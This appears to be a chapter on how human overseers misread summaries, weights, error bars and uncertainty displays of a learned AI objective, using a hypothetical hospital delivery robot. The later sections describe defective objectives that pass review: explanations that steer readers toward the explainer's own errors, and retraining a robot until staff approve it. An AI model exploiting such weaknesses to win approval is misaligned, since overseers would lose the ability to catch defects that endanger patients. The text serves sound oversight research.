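The final experiment had 1,277 new participants. Those who saw only the posts were right 50.2% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Those who saw explanations trained on decisions were right 63.8% of the time. Five other kinds of explanation gave accuracies between 51.2% and 55.2%. One of these was trained on 18,891 choices about which explanation people preferred, and it produced explanations that people liked but that barely improved their accuracy.

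For posts written by an AI, 81.4% of the explanations from the version trained on decisions pointed toward the right answer, compared with less than 40% for every other method. Most of the other methods' explanations for these posts cited features that readers associate with human authors, which encouraged the wrong answer.

In a second task, people read speeches from the US Congress and guessed the speaker's party. They were right 61.7% of the time with explanations trained on decisions, 51.2% with explanations from a model that had only seen examples of the task, and 50.7% with no explanations.

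The study also tried replacing the human volunteers with a language model during training, which gave an accuracy of only 55.2%. With the same untrained explanations that left people at 51.3%, the language model made the right decision 76.4% of the time, probably because it already had enough information about AI writing to need little help. This is a good reason to test summaries of reward models on people, since a language-model judge may correctly interpret a description that would mislead a nurse.

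An overseer's task differs from spotting AI text, so any benefit for learned objectives remains a prediction. To train explanations in the same way, engineers would need thousands of human verdicts on objectives that they already know to be sound or defective. Readers may also follow hints without understanding more, because an explainer can raise their accuracy by choosing cues that point to its own answer. They would then repeat its errors, so a fair test would include cases that the explainer gets wrong.

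### "Usually avoids people"

Written summaries often contain words such as "usually", "rarely" and "likely". In *Words or Numbers?* (2014), Büchter and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials of written information about the side effects of medicines. The trials used words such as "common" and "rare", which European guidelines tie to fixed ranges. "Common", for example, means that between 1% and 10% of patients have the side effect. People who read the words overestimated the risks, generally by much more than people who read numbers.

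The same probability term also means different things to different people. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, asked people what probabilities they took from sentences in the panel's reports. Readers tended to interpret the terms as closer to 50% than the panel intended, and their interpretations varied with their political ideology and beliefs about climate change.

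These results suggest that many overseers who read in a summary that the robot "rarely" passes close to people will overestimate how often it does, and some may reject a sound objective. They also suggest that overseers who read that the robot "usually avoids people" will disagree about how often that is, and those who already like the robot may take it to mean nearly always.

Budescu and colleagues also tested a remedy, printing the numerical range next to the word. This made readers' interpretations more consistent and closer to the reports' intended meaning, whatever the readers' views on the climate. A summary of the robot's behavior could use the same format: "usually avoids people (82 of 100 trips)".

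That would settle what "usually" means but leave a bigger problem with "avoids". Suppose that on 80 of the 100 trips, the quickest route has nobody on it. On the other 20, the robot has to choose between a quick route past people and a slower one around them.

| | Intended objective | Learned objective |
|---|---|---|
| Kept away from people, all trips | 96 of 100 | 82 of 100 |
| Kept away from people when this took longer | 16 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

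The summary "usually avoids people" is true of both objectives, and adding "82 of 100 trips" makes the defective one sound considerate. On most of those 82 trips, the robot had no reason to go near anyone, much like the trips that satisfied the rule about slowing down because there was no patient to slow down for. Most readers will also take "avoids" to suggest that the robot gives something up to keep its distance, which it did only twice.

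A number in a written summary helps only if it counts the trips on which the robot had to choose between keeping away from people and saving time. "When keeping away from people took longer, the robot did so on 2 of 20 trips" contains no vague words, and readers can understand it without knowing about weights or logic. Studies of health and climate information suggest that overseers would read it more accurately than "usually avoids people", but nobody seems to have tested such sentences on people who must approve or reject a learned objective.

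## Showing uncertainty about what was learned

A written summary or a table of weights usually describes only the objective the system will act on, but the data behind it often fit many others. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) showed that several reward functions can fit demonstrations or comparisons equally well, even with unlimited data.

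The delivery robot has a similar problem with closeness to people, because its demonstrators worked in nearly empty corridors. Suppose an engineer keeps the other two weights fixed, calculates which closeness weights are reasonably compatible with the demonstrations, and gets a range from −0.6 to −0.02:

```
−0.6              −0.4              −0.22          −0.05 −0.02
├───────────────────┼─────────────────┼────────────────┼──┤
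                intended         A and B tie        learned
```

The robot will act on the weight it learned, −0.05, but the weight the staff want is uncertain. The range includes both −0.05 and the −0.4 they intended. Route A is better if the weight is weaker than about −0.22, and route B is better if it is stronger. A table that lists only −0.05 describes the robot accurately, but an overseer could easily mistake the number for a well-supported estimate of what the staff want.

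Some of this uncertainty is harmless. Skalse and colleagues note that ambiguity does not matter if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same outcome in the intended use. At night, when the corridors are empty, every weight in the range sends the robot down the shorter one. The uncertainty matters when the robot moves to a busy ward, where different weights can lead to different routes. An engineer who checked the range only in the original corridors would see no difference and miss the problem. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) notes that earlier researchers ran into this problem when they tried to transfer a learned reward to a new environment.

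### What an error bar can mean

The engineer might draw the range as an error bar from −0.6 to −0.02. If the bar has no label, an overseer could interpret its length in at least three ways.

| Source of the spread | What the overseer would conclude | What could be done about it |
|---|---|---|
| An unknown weight | The staff agree on a weight, but the engineer doesn't know where in the range it lies | Collect demonstrations or choices from busy corridors |
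| Disagreement | Some staff want −0.6 and others want −0.02 | Decide whose preference counts |
| Random outcomes | The effect of closeness varies from trip to trip as corridors fill and empty | Plan for the bad trips |

More data can narrow down an unknown weight, but it will not make the staff agree or the corridors predictable.

Scientists use error bars to show different things. *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects* (Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman, 2020) cites a review of articles published in *Nature Methods* in 2012. In 49% of cases, error bars showed the standard error, which measures how precisely researchers know an average. In 42%, they showed the standard deviation, which measures how much individual values vary. Another 5% had no explanation.

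A probability can hide the same difference. Suppose the intended and learned objectives are equally plausible. The probability that people prefer route B is 0.96 under one and 0.04 under the other, so the average is about 0.5. The engineer would also report 0.5 if the objective were certain and the two routes scored the same. Asking the staff which route they prefer would nearly settle which objective is correct in the first case, but in the second their answers would be random and the choice of route would hardly matter.

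Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, distinguish these cases when they infer what a language model's training rewarded:

total uncertainty = average uncertainty within each candidate reward + uncertainty from disagreement between candidates

For routes A and B, the total uncertainty is one bit, with about 0.25 bits from within the candidates and 0.75 from disagreement between them. For the tie, the whole bit comes from within the candidates. Like a single Bradley-Terry probability, the formula still cannot distinguish disagreement among people from inconsistent choices.

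### Narrow bars and overconfident readers

People with experience in statistics can still misread error bars. Belia and colleagues (2005), in *Researchers misunderstand confidence intervals and standard error bars*, asked researchers who had published in psychology, neuroscience and medicine to adjust a figure until two averages with error bars were just significantly different. The 473 responses suggested that many leading researchers had severe misconceptions about how the bars relate to significance. One common mistake is to assume that overlapping bars rule out a significant difference. An overseer who compares the robot before and after retraining could make this mistake and conclude that nothing had changed.

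Hofman and colleagues tested a different error, mistaking certainty about an average for certainty about individual outcomes. Participants imagined competing against an equally skilled opponent to slide a boulder farther and win 250 "Ice Dollars". They could rent a special boulder that slid 104 metres on average instead of 100. Individual slides varied so much that the special boulder would win only 57% of the time.

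Of the 1,743 people analysed, some saw 95% confidence intervals, which show how precisely the averages are known, on an axis from 99 to 105 metres. Others saw 95% prediction intervals, which cover 95% of individual slides, on an axis from 70 to 130 metres. When the caption described only the interval in the picture, people who saw confidence intervals put their chance of winning at 86% on average, compared with 67% for those who saw prediction intervals. They would also pay 80 Ice Dollars for the boulder, compared with 50, though its expected benefit was only 17.5. Explaining both intervals in the caption brought these prices closer, to 72 and 54.

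The axis accounts for part of the effect. In a second experiment with 1,830 people, drawing the confidence intervals on the wider axis lowered the average price from 88 to 70, but people who saw prediction intervals still offered 52. People who saw confidence intervals also responded less to differences in the special boulder's true chance of winning. When that chance was 76% instead of 57%, their average estimate was 3 points higher, partly because many of their estimates were already close to 100%. The average estimate from people who saw prediction intervals was 10 points higher.

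An engineer could easily mislead an overseer by showing only the confidence interval for an average. Suppose the robot averages 11 seconds close to people per trip over 1,000 simulated trips, with a standard deviation of 5 seconds. The 95% confidence interval for the average runs from 10.7 to 11.3 seconds, while 95% of individual trips fall between about 1 and 21 seconds. Both ranges are correct, but overseers who see only the first will probably think the robot is far more consistent than it is.

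### Dots that people can count

A quantile dot plot shows a distribution as a small number of equally likely outcomes. To draw one with 20 dots, a designer divides the distribution into 20 parts of equal probability, puts a dot in the middle of each, and stacks dots that fall close together. Each dot represents a 5% chance, so readers can count dots instead of judging areas.

In *When (ish) is My Bus?*, Kay, Kola and colleagues (2016) designed these plots for bus arrival predictions and tested them on 541 people, most of whom already used a bus app. Participants estimated probabilities such as the chance of a bus coming within ten minutes. Their estimates were about 1.15 times more precise with 20 dots than with a smooth probability curve. With 100 dots, the estimates were no more precise than with the curve, perhaps because people will not count that many. The 20-dot plot was also the only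 display with which more confident people tended to be more accurate, although the relationship was weak.

Reading a probability slightly better does not guarantee a better decision. In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) therefore paid people according to when they chose to arrive at a bus stop. The analysis covered 408 people, who each made up to 40 decisions using one of ten displays. By the end, people who saw 50 dots made choices worth 97% of the best possible expected payoff, about five percentage points more than people who saw only a predicted time. The people who saw dots also made more consistent decisions. People who saw a curve showing the chance that the bus had not yet come did nearly as well.

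Describing uncertainty in a sentence gave uneven results. People who read that the bus had an 85% chance of arriving at or after a given time did little better than people given no information about uncertainty, while sentences that used 60% and 99% worked better. A sentence with a single cut-off may not give the one the reader needs. For example, telling an overseer that the closeness weight is almost certainly stronger than −0.02 does not help if the choice of route depends on whether it is stronger than −0.22.

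The bus passengers learned the result of each decision before making the next, feedback that overseers usually lack. With the best displays, their decisions improved by about five points over the session, as much as those displays' final advantage over having no uncertainty information. Someone who sees a dot plot for the first time and approves one robot may therefore benefit much less.

### Animated outcomes and forecast cones

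Another way to avoid abstract bars is a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation that shows one random outcome after another so viewers can judge how often something happens by watching. Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, found that people judged two or three quantities much more accurately from these animations than from error bars or violin plots. For a single quantity, all three formats did about equally well on most questions. Animation might suit learned objectives, since an overseer often has to compare two routes whose scores change together.

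However, a still picture may do just as well. Hofman and colleagues also tested animated boulder slides and found no significant difference from prediction intervals in either price or estimated chance of winning. *Insufficient evidence for interactive or animated graphics for communicating probability* (Ancker, Benda and Zikmund-Fisher, 2024) found that only 24 of 181 studies of health-risk graphics used animation or interaction. Those studies gave no strong evidence of an advantage over static graphics, and in one of them people performed worse with moving icons. In *Cool but Counterproductive*, people who had to draw the risk graphic themselves also did worse on several measures. The researchers suspect that working out the unfamiliar task used up participants' attention.

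The review covered only health information, so it does not contradict the results on comparing quantities. But a designer would need a better reason to animate an objective than that people find movement engaging. Making people feel uncertain is different from helping them judge how uncertain something is. Trevena, Bonner and colleagues (2021) report in *Current Challenges When Using Numbers in Patient Decision Aids* that scattering the coloured icons in an array can make people feel more uncertain, but people read the array more accurately when the icons are grouped.

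On its forecast maps, the US National Hurricane Center draws a cone that widens as the forecast looks further ahead, because the path of the storm's centre becomes less certain. People often mistake the cone's width for the storm's size. *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes an earlier experiment in which people who saw a cone were more likely to report that the storm was growing than people who saw a set of possible paths. People who saw a cone also expected more damage along the centre of the forecast at later times, while those who saw paths expected less.

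Padilla and colleagues confirmed in their own experiments that viewers can misread the cone as showing the storm's size. Separate paths gave people a better sense of the distribution, but people could give too much weight to a single path when judging a particular location. A shaded band around the robot's predicted route could also look like a danger zone that grows as the robot travels. Drawing several routes would avoid this, but a nurse might then worry more about a bed that one line happens to touch than about a bed between two lines.

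### Trust and the decision to accept

The evidence suggests that printing a numerical range does little to make people distrust the whole system, though engineers may hesitate to print one for fear that it will. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) gave 1,122 people a short text with an estimate of unemployment, tiger numbers or global warming. Some texts included a numerical range, and others included a statement that the estimate could be "somewhat higher or lower".

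Average trust in the number was 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence caused a significant drop. It also slightly reduced trust in the writers of the report, but this did not happen again in a second experiment. In a larger study of COVID-19 statistics, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues tested a numerical range on 10,519 people (*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, 2023). The range may have slightly lowered trust in the number but did not affect trust in the source.

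People barely responded to the size of the range, which is more worrying for an overseer. In their second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues found that halving or doubling the width of the original range made no significant difference to how uncertain the number seemed. They suggest that people without context could not tell whether a range was wide. A range of −0.6 to −0.02 has even less context than an unemployment figure. Overseers will probably notice that the weight is uncertain without realising that one end of the range favours route A and the other favours route B.

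These studies measured trust but did not ask anyone to approve or reject anything, so they provide little evidence about how stated uncertainty would affect that decision. Trust is also a poor measure of success here, because an overseer who learns that the data are compatible with −0.4 should be less willing to accept a robot that acts on −0.05. Marking the tie at −0.22 on the range would show the overseer why. The form should also let the overseer ask for more evidence, since someone who can only approve or reject may just follow their existing inclination.

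### Ways to show many possible objectives

An interval for each weight is the simplest display, but it does not show how likely the weights within it are. For example, the interval for the closeness weight might run from −0.6 to −0.02. If all weights in that interval are equally likely, there is a 35% chance that the right weight favours route A. If the weight is equally likely to fall in any part of the interval whose ends differ by a factor of two, such as −0.02 to −0.04 or −0.2 to −0.4, the chance is 71%.

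Showing a separate interval for each weight can also suggest combinations that the data rule out. When travel time and distance rose and fell together in training, the data determined only the sum of their weights, which was −0.1. From intervals of −0.3 to −0.1 for time and 0 to +0.2 for distance, an overseer might imagine a robot with weights of −0.3 and 0, which sum to −0.3 instead.

A dot plot of one choice avoids both problems. The one below uses the doubling assumption and shows 20 equally likely closeness weights, one per dot. Each dot's position shows which route that weight favours and by how much, converted into seconds of travel.

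```
B by more than 40 s   ●●
B by 20–40 s          ●
B by 0–20 s           ●●●
A by 0–20 s           ●●●●
A by 20–40 s          ●●●●●●●●●●
```

Fourteen dots favour A and six favour B. The robot will certainly take A, so the caption has to explain that the dots represent what the staff might want. Otherwise an overseer could conclude that the robot will take B on six trips out of 20.

The engineer could instead show a few complete objectives and the behavior each would produce. Here are four, each representing a quarter of the probability. All have the same weights on travel time and spills.

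| Closeness weight | Extra travel accepted to spare people one second | Route A or B | Save 10 s by spending 15 s more near people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.03 | 0.3 s | A | Yes |
| −0.07 | 0.7 s | A | No |
| −0.17 | 1.7 s | A | No |
| −0.4 | 4 s | B | No |

Staff can see from this table what remains unsettled and which answers would settle it. But they may assume that the right objective must be one of the four, or focus on the most alarming row, just as people can give too much weight to one hurricane path.

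We can predict from the bus and boulder studies that the dot plot will work best when the overseer already knows which choice matters. The candidate table should be better for finding which choices are in dispute, since the dot plot covers only one at a time. Intervals on weights will probably work least well, because the reader still has to work out the behaviour from them. Nobody seems to have tested these predictions by comparing the three formats on people judging a learned objective.

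Recent work has focused on calculating the uncertainty. Bou and colleagues compared text that language models wrote before and after they were trained to be less toxic, then inferred a distribution over the weights of a reward that could explain the change. They used a toxicity classifier as the standard instead of human raters. Their charts show how the distribution narrows over five rounds of data and how well the predicted probabilities match the results. The experiments tested the method, but not whether an auditor could read the charts.

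The distribution of candidate rewards did help identify altered prompts. When the researchers inserted irrelevant keywords into prompts, the candidate rewards disagreed more about the resulting texts. Ranking cases by this disagreement put an altered case above an unaltered one 86–88% of the time, compared with 55–58% for the toxicity score alone and 50% for guessing. An overseer could not use intervals on the reward weights, because the weights apply to a language model's internal features, which have no plain names. A dot plot could still show which of two answers each candidate reward scores higher.

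A narrow distribution may still be wrong. Bou and colleagues found that five rounds of updating produced a much tighter distribution than a single round, but the reward's accuracy on pairs of texts was about the same, at 75% and 76%, though some other measures improved. For the delivery robot, a method that assumes demonstrators paid equal attention to everything might give a range of −0.07 to −0.03 for the closeness weight, which leaves out the value the staff want. All 20 dots would favour route A, and the overseer would see no sign of doubt unless the engineer printed the assumption next to them: "This assumes that the demonstrators were paying attention to how close they passed to people."

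## The question asked and the skill of the reader

Two overseers can look at the same dot plot of closeness weights and reach different verdicts. The hospital may have asked them different questions, or one of them may be better at reading graphs.

### Gain and loss wording

"The robot avoids people on 90% of trips" and "the robot crowds people on 10% of trips" state the same fact, provided that every trip counts as one or the other, but the second sounds worse. Psychologists call this kind of rewording framing. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes* (Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2013) reports that people often avoid risks when they read about possible gains, such as the chance of survival, and accept more risk when they read about possible losses. In clinical situations, however, the effect varies from case to case.

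Buljan, Tokalić and colleagues (2020) tested wording much like the robot's in *Framing the numerical findings of Cochrane plain language summaries*. They gave 91 first-year medical students three summaries of medical evidence. One group read, for example, that a treatment was effective for 4 out of 10 people, and the other read that it was ineffective for 6 out of 10. Comprehension averaged 9.2 out of 12 with the positive wording and 8.6 with the negative, not a clear difference. Readiness to use the treatment, the closest measure to an overseer's approval, was also similar (16.6 and 17.1 out of 30). In *Communicating personalized risks from COVID-19*, stating the chance of surviving instead of the chance of dying had no overall effect on whether people could report the percentage correctly.

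Framing may therefore matter less for the robot than designers fear. But the trial had about 45 people per group, so it could have missed a small effect. Its treatment also worked for 4 in 10 people, which sounds mediocre in either wording, whereas the robot's 90% sounds excellent. Designers can state both outcomes in a few extra words: "avoids people on 90 of 100 trips and crowds them on 10".

### Numbers that are hard to judge alone

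Readers have a bigger problem when they have no way to judge a number. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999) demonstrated this in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* with an invented entrance exam. Each of 294 students saw one applicant's score and rated that applicant's potential from 0 to 10. All the students knew that higher scores were better, but they had different information about what counted as high.

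| What the students knew | Score 1,100 | Score 1,200 | Score 1,300 | Score 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 5.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| The average is 1,250 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.8 |
| Scores run from 1,100 to 1,400 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6.5 | 8.3 |

Without context, students rated the worst possible score almost the same as the best. Knowing the average helped them tell good scores from bad ones, but they still rated 1,100 and 1,200 about the same. Only students who knew the range changed their ratings with each step in the score.

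An overseer who sees only a closeness weight of −0.05 is like the students in the top row, and will probably consider it neither good nor bad. Marking −0.22, where routes A and B tie, would work like the average, because it would show the overseer that the weight is on the wrong side but not how serious that is. An overseer who sees the intended weight of −0.4 can tell that −0.05 is eight times too small.

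Comparing options can reverse people's preferences. Hsee (1996), in *The Evaluability Hypothesis*, asked 202 students how much they would pay for two CD players. One had less distortion (0.003%, compared with 0.01%) but held 5 discs instead of 20. Some students priced both players, and others saw only one.

| | Less distortion, 5 discs | More distortion, 20 discs |
|---|---|---|
| Seen together | $228 | $204 |
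| Seen alone | $212 | $256 |
| Seen together, with the usual range of distortion | $222 | $186 |
| Seen alone, with the usual range of distortion | $222 | $177 |

Few students knew whether 0.01% was a lot of distortion, so those who saw only one player judged it by how many discs it held. Adding one sentence that gave the usual range (0.002% to 0.012%) removed the reversal.

Explaining only one of two numbers can reverse which option people prefer, depending on whether they see one option or both. In another of Hsee's experiments, students priced televisions with unexplained ratings for picture clarity and warranty. Once they learned that the warranty rating was a number of months, students who saw only one television tended to offer more if it had the longer warranty, while students who saw both still preferred the one with the clearer picture. A table that gives travel time in seconds but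 closeness in points could similarly draw an overseer's attention to travel time.

A full reversal of preference is less reliable than the change in influence behind it. In Hsee's hiring study, students offered more to a programmer with high grades when they saw one candidate, but more to a programmer with greater experience when they saw both. *Choice Bracketing revisited* (Wong and Feldman, 2025) repeated the study with 896 people. Seeing both candidates raised the average offer to the experienced programmer by roughly $9,000, but only to about the same level as the offer to the programmer with high grades. *The Closing-the-Gap Effect* did find a full reversal, among 273 people deciding whether to buy sweets from students with a sales goal. A comparison can help an overseer even without a full reversal, as long as it makes them notice the closeness weight.

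### Asking which objective is right

The hospital could therefore ask staff which of several objectives is right, instead of whether this one is. Comparing objectives would give the weights some meaning and keep staff from just saying yes, as many people did when they checked written rules. *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments* cites earlier findings that when people judge options side by side, they take longer and rely more on quantities and less on feelings.

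The choice of alternatives can determine the answer. The robot's −0.05 looks considerate next to −0.02 because it is two and a half times as strong. If an engineer offers only those two, staff may confidently choose a bad objective, so the form needs a "none of these" option.

Comparing options side by side can also exaggerate differences that hardly matter. Hsee found that people who compared two second-hand music dictionaries offered more for the one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover than for a like-new one with 10,000. The economics blog Marginal Revolution's post *On Preferring A to B, while also preferring B to A* (2018) questions whether they were right, since a longer dictionary is heavier and slower to use. The post adds that a seller could advertise a screen with a billion colours to distract buyers from its shorter battery life. Hsee and colleagues describe someone who buys an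 ugly pair of loudspeakers because they sound slightly better in the shop. At home, the buyer has no other pair to compare the sound with but still sees the ugly speakers. Similarly, patients live with only one robot, so they may never notice a two-second difference in travel time that stands out in a table.

Irrelevant numbers are another risk in a comparison table. Walker, Stange and colleagues (2019), in *Graphical Depiction of Statistical Information Improves Gambling-Related Judgments*, showed 193 people three scratch cards, with the number of unclaimed prizes and the percentage of stakes that each card pays back. The number of prizes is uninformative without the number of cards left. Although the researchers had explained both numbers, people rated their chance of winning higher for the card with the most prizes and the lowest payback (3.68 on a seven-point scale) than for the card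 with the fewest prizes and the highest payback (3.04). As the paper's title indicates, drawing the statistics as a graph improved judgments. A large "tests passed" figure next to the robot's weights could be just as distracting if none of the tests involved people.

A fairer version of the question would ask staff to choose among four objectives without telling them which is the robot's. Under these objectives, the robot would accept 0.2, 0.5, 2 and 4 seconds of extra travel time, respectively, to spare people one second. The robot's actual figure is 0.5. Anyone who picked 4 seconds would have found the defect without having to reject anyone's work. If three people guessed independently, the chance that all three would pick the robot's objective is 1 in 64. This procedure is untested, and it would cover only the trade-offs that someone thought to include.

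### Displays that steer the answer

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues used displays, training and questions to change the preferences people gave. In their study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the feedback was people's choices between pairs of clips, and training relies on an assumption about how people make those choices. The usual assumption, called partial return, is that people compare the total reward within each clip. Another, called regret, is that they compare how far the decisions in each clip fall short of the best available ones.

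Partial return and regret can predict different choices between the same clips. Suppose the delivery robot drives towards the ward for ten seconds in one clip and away from it for ten seconds in another, with nobody nearby. Both clips earn −1, so partial return predicts that people will choose each clip half the time. But driving away makes the whole trip 20 seconds longer, which lowers its total reward by 2 points, so regret predicts that people will choose the first clip with probability 0.88. If they do, an algorithm that assumes partial return will misinterpret their choices and may learn the wrong reward.

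Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's choices fit the model of how people choose, whereas most researchers look for a better model. Their participants judged pairs of clips from a grid game in which a vehicle loses points for each move, gains 50 at its destination and loses 50 if it hits a sheep. Everyone learned these scoring rules first, so the researchers knew which objective participants were supposed to judge by and could try to change only how they turned it into choices.

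| What the researchers changed | People per group | Choices moved towards partial return | Choices moved towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Trained people in one game and tested them in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Slightly | Not significantly |

In the experiment that displayed the numbers, nobody told participants to use them, but their choices still moved towards whichever number they saw. For the rewording, one group read the neutral question "Which path do you prefer?", while other groups read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

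A further experiment added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random exit, so a good decision could end badly. One group had to say which path they would "prefer to start with". The researchers meant this question to draw attention to the points earned and where the vehicle ended up, but it significantly shifted choices towards regret. Even the people who write a question may not be able to predict how it will affect the answers.

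In most cases, reward functions learned from the altered choices led to good behaviour more often than those learned from ordinary choices. The clearest exception was training people in partial return within the same game, which changed their choices as intended but led to worse learned rewards.

Most of these groups were very small. The statistical tests also treated each choice as separate evidence, although each person made about 50 choices. The researchers excluded 19 of 49 people in the main training experiment and 33 of 60 in the main rewording experiment for misunderstanding the game or not paying attention. The results therefore describe people who understood the task fairly well.

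People can learn from a number when making one judgment and be swayed by the same number when making another. A person who sees that driving away from the ward loses 2 points learns something the clip does not show. Following the numbers was also reasonable in the experiment because they came from the objective that participants had just learned.

A robot's learned objective may be wrong, and so may the scores it produces. Suppose hospital staff see scores of −8 for route A and −11.1 for route B, and are asked which route is better. Those who follow the scores will choose A. If B is actually better, their answers will seem to confirm the robot's mistake, and training the robot on those answers will reinforce it. The hospital can avoid this by recording each person's choice before showing any scores. To test whether a display helps people judge the routes or just leads them to agree with the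 robot, researchers could show some people deliberately wrong scores and see whether they object.

The wording of the question matters for similar reasons. If the robot rushes through a crowded day room and nobody happens to step in its way, the outcome is good but the decision is bad. Staff who are asked whether the trip went well may therefore not report a fault that they would report if asked whether the robot decided well.

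### Numeracy and graph literacy

Readers also differ in numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers, and in graph literacy, the same ability for graphs. *Using Visual Aids to Improve Communication of Risks about Health* reports that graphs do not help everyone equally and that people with high graph literacy draw more complex conclusions from them. The evidence is mixed on whether to give numerate staff a table and everyone else a picture.

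In *The effects of numeracy and presentation format on judgments of contingency*, people judged how strongly two things were related. More numerate people were more accurate with both a table and a bar graph, and the graph improved accuracy for both high- and low-numeracy people. An earlier study had found that icon arrays were especially useful to less numerate people, perhaps because the groups in that study were the same size and so easier to compare by eye. *Comparing the impact of an icon array versus a bar graph* found no significant difference in understanding between the two kinds of graph among 407 people, balanced between high and low skill.

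The pattern is similar for education. Aubertin, Frese and colleagues (2023), in *Efficacy of Three Numerical Presentation Formats on Lay People's Comprehension*, gave 227 people a table about antibiotics for bronchitis, with the results as frequencies, percentages or bars. Understanding was nearly the same in all three groups. People with less schooling reported the exact figures less accurately than people with more schooling when they saw percentages, but about as accurately when they saw frequencies. The gap was small, and the study included few people with little schooling.

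Skill may change how people read a display more than which display suits them. *How Do People Process Different Representations of Statistical Information?* describes research suggesting that more numerate people tend to count the icons in an array, while less numerate people take in the whole picture. A more numerate overseer might therefore learn from an array that 18 of 67 flags are real, and a less numerate one that most are false. Printing the count next to the array serves both. Skill does not always help. *Animated Randomness, Avatars, Movement, and Personalization in Risk Graphics* mentions an earlier study in which interactive features were associated with lower understanding, but only among more numerate people.

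These results give a hospital little reason to design separate displays for nurses and engineers. It would probably be more useful to give readers a practice question with a known answer, such as which of two routes a sample robot will take. Anyone who gets it wrong can ask for help before judging the real robot.

### Whether experts make the same mistakes

Most of the people in these studies were patients, students or members of the public, whereas an overseer may be an engineer. But experts make the same basic mistakes with several kinds of display. Only one of 24 physicians solved a diagnostic problem that used conditional probabilities, many published researchers misread error bars, and people familiar with formal logic were just as confident in their wrong answers about rules as in their right ones.

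Similar evidence comes from data scientists using interpretability tools, which are programs that show what influenced a model's output. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites a study by Kaur and colleagues in which data scientists often misused these tools and trusted the results too much. *A Comprehensive Review on Financial Explainable AI* (2023) describes a survey that found similar problems, especially with widely used tools. It adds that data scientists who have spent a long time building a model may more readily accept an explanation that fits what they already believe. The engineer who trained the delivery robot may therefore be the wrong person to approve it, even if they can read its weights well.

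But expertise helps with some things. In their second trial, Buljan and colleagues asked 95 students of medicine, dentistry and pharmacy and 150 members of the public two questions about side effects in each of two summaries. The students averaged 1.51 and 1.77 correct answers, and the public averaged 0.93 and 1.35. Neither percentages nor simple frequencies had a clear advantage. In the study of rules, people familiar with formal logic also did somewhat better than others.

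Familiarity should help most with numbers that are hard to judge alone, because an expert already knows the range. But Hsee and colleagues describe business students whose preferences between job offers reversed even though they presumably had some idea of normal salaries. Familiarity may also be limited to one system. An engineer who has worked with this delivery robot for a year may know that −0.05 is a weak penalty, but would have to check the units before judging the same number on another robot.

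The reply therefore holds fairly well for probabilities, error bars, written rules and explanations of models. It is unclear whether it holds for tables of reward weights, because engineers may know the units and ranges that other readers overlook.

### What short training achieves

The training that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave people worked but was demanding. Participants who learned to calculate partial return or regret took about twice as long to complete the study as untrained participants. When they moved to a new game, only the training in partial return still affected their choices. People trained in regret also reported more trouble concentrating, and the researchers suspect these participants were tired. They may also have had less to learn, because untrained people already tended to choose by regret. This suggests teaching overseers one simple rule, such as "compare swings,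 not weights", on the kind of system they will judge.

The researchers tested people right after the training, so the results do not show how long its effect lasts. Aubertin and colleagues cite one study in which people understood the content of a fact table better than that of a plain text six weeks later, and another that found a small benefit over six months. Remembering facts about a medicine differs from keeping a skill, so a hospital should not assume that the effect of one lesson will last for years.

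Training can also teach people the right answer without changing what they do. Walker and colleagues describe experiments in which people could win by drawing a red jelly bean from one of two bowls, one with 7 red beans in 100 and the other with 1 in 10. Many people chose the first bowl, including some who said they knew the second gave a better chance. An overseer may also know that a large number of passed tests proves little and still find it reassuring. Improving the display is safer where possible, since one sentence about the range was enough to correct the CD players' prices.

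### How an overseer's job differs from a patient's

Unlike a patient, who may read a risk leaflet once, an overseer may judge dozens of objectives. Hsee and colleagues point out that people who see options one after another may compare each with those they remember. If the last ten robots all had closeness weights near −0.05, another weight near −0.05 will probably look normal, even if all eleven are wrong. The display should always include the value the staff want, so nobody has to rely on memory.

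Overseers may also have less time than study participants. Side-by-side judgments are slower, and people who saw reward bars together with saliency maps ran out of time most often. The students in Buljan and colleagues' first trial had no time limit, and a display that works best under that condition could do badly at the end of a busy shift.

Overseers also lack the feedback that helped the bus passengers improve. A hospital may never find out that it approved a bad objective unless someone complains or gets hurt.

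The most serious difference is that a learned objective may have been optimised to look good. The risk of a side effect stays the same however a leaflet presents it, but engineers can keep retraining a robot until the staff approve it. Suppose every new version has the same defect, and the staff mistakenly approve a defective version 10% of the time. If the engineers submit up to 20 versions and stop at the first approval, the chance that a defective robot gets through is

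1 − 0.9²⁰ = 0.88

This assumes that mistakes are independent, which is too pessimistic if staff remember the defect and too optimistic if they get tired of rejecting robots.

Repeated retraining would also favour versions that do well on whatever the display makes easy to judge. If a product is better in obvious ways but worse in ways that are hard to judge, Hsee advises the seller to have it evaluated alone. A robot that is fast and never spills, but passes too close to people, is that kind of product. Engineers could produce one without meaning to, by keeping the version that the staff liked. To guard against this, the hospital could keep some test routes and questions from the engineers and use them only once, on the final version.
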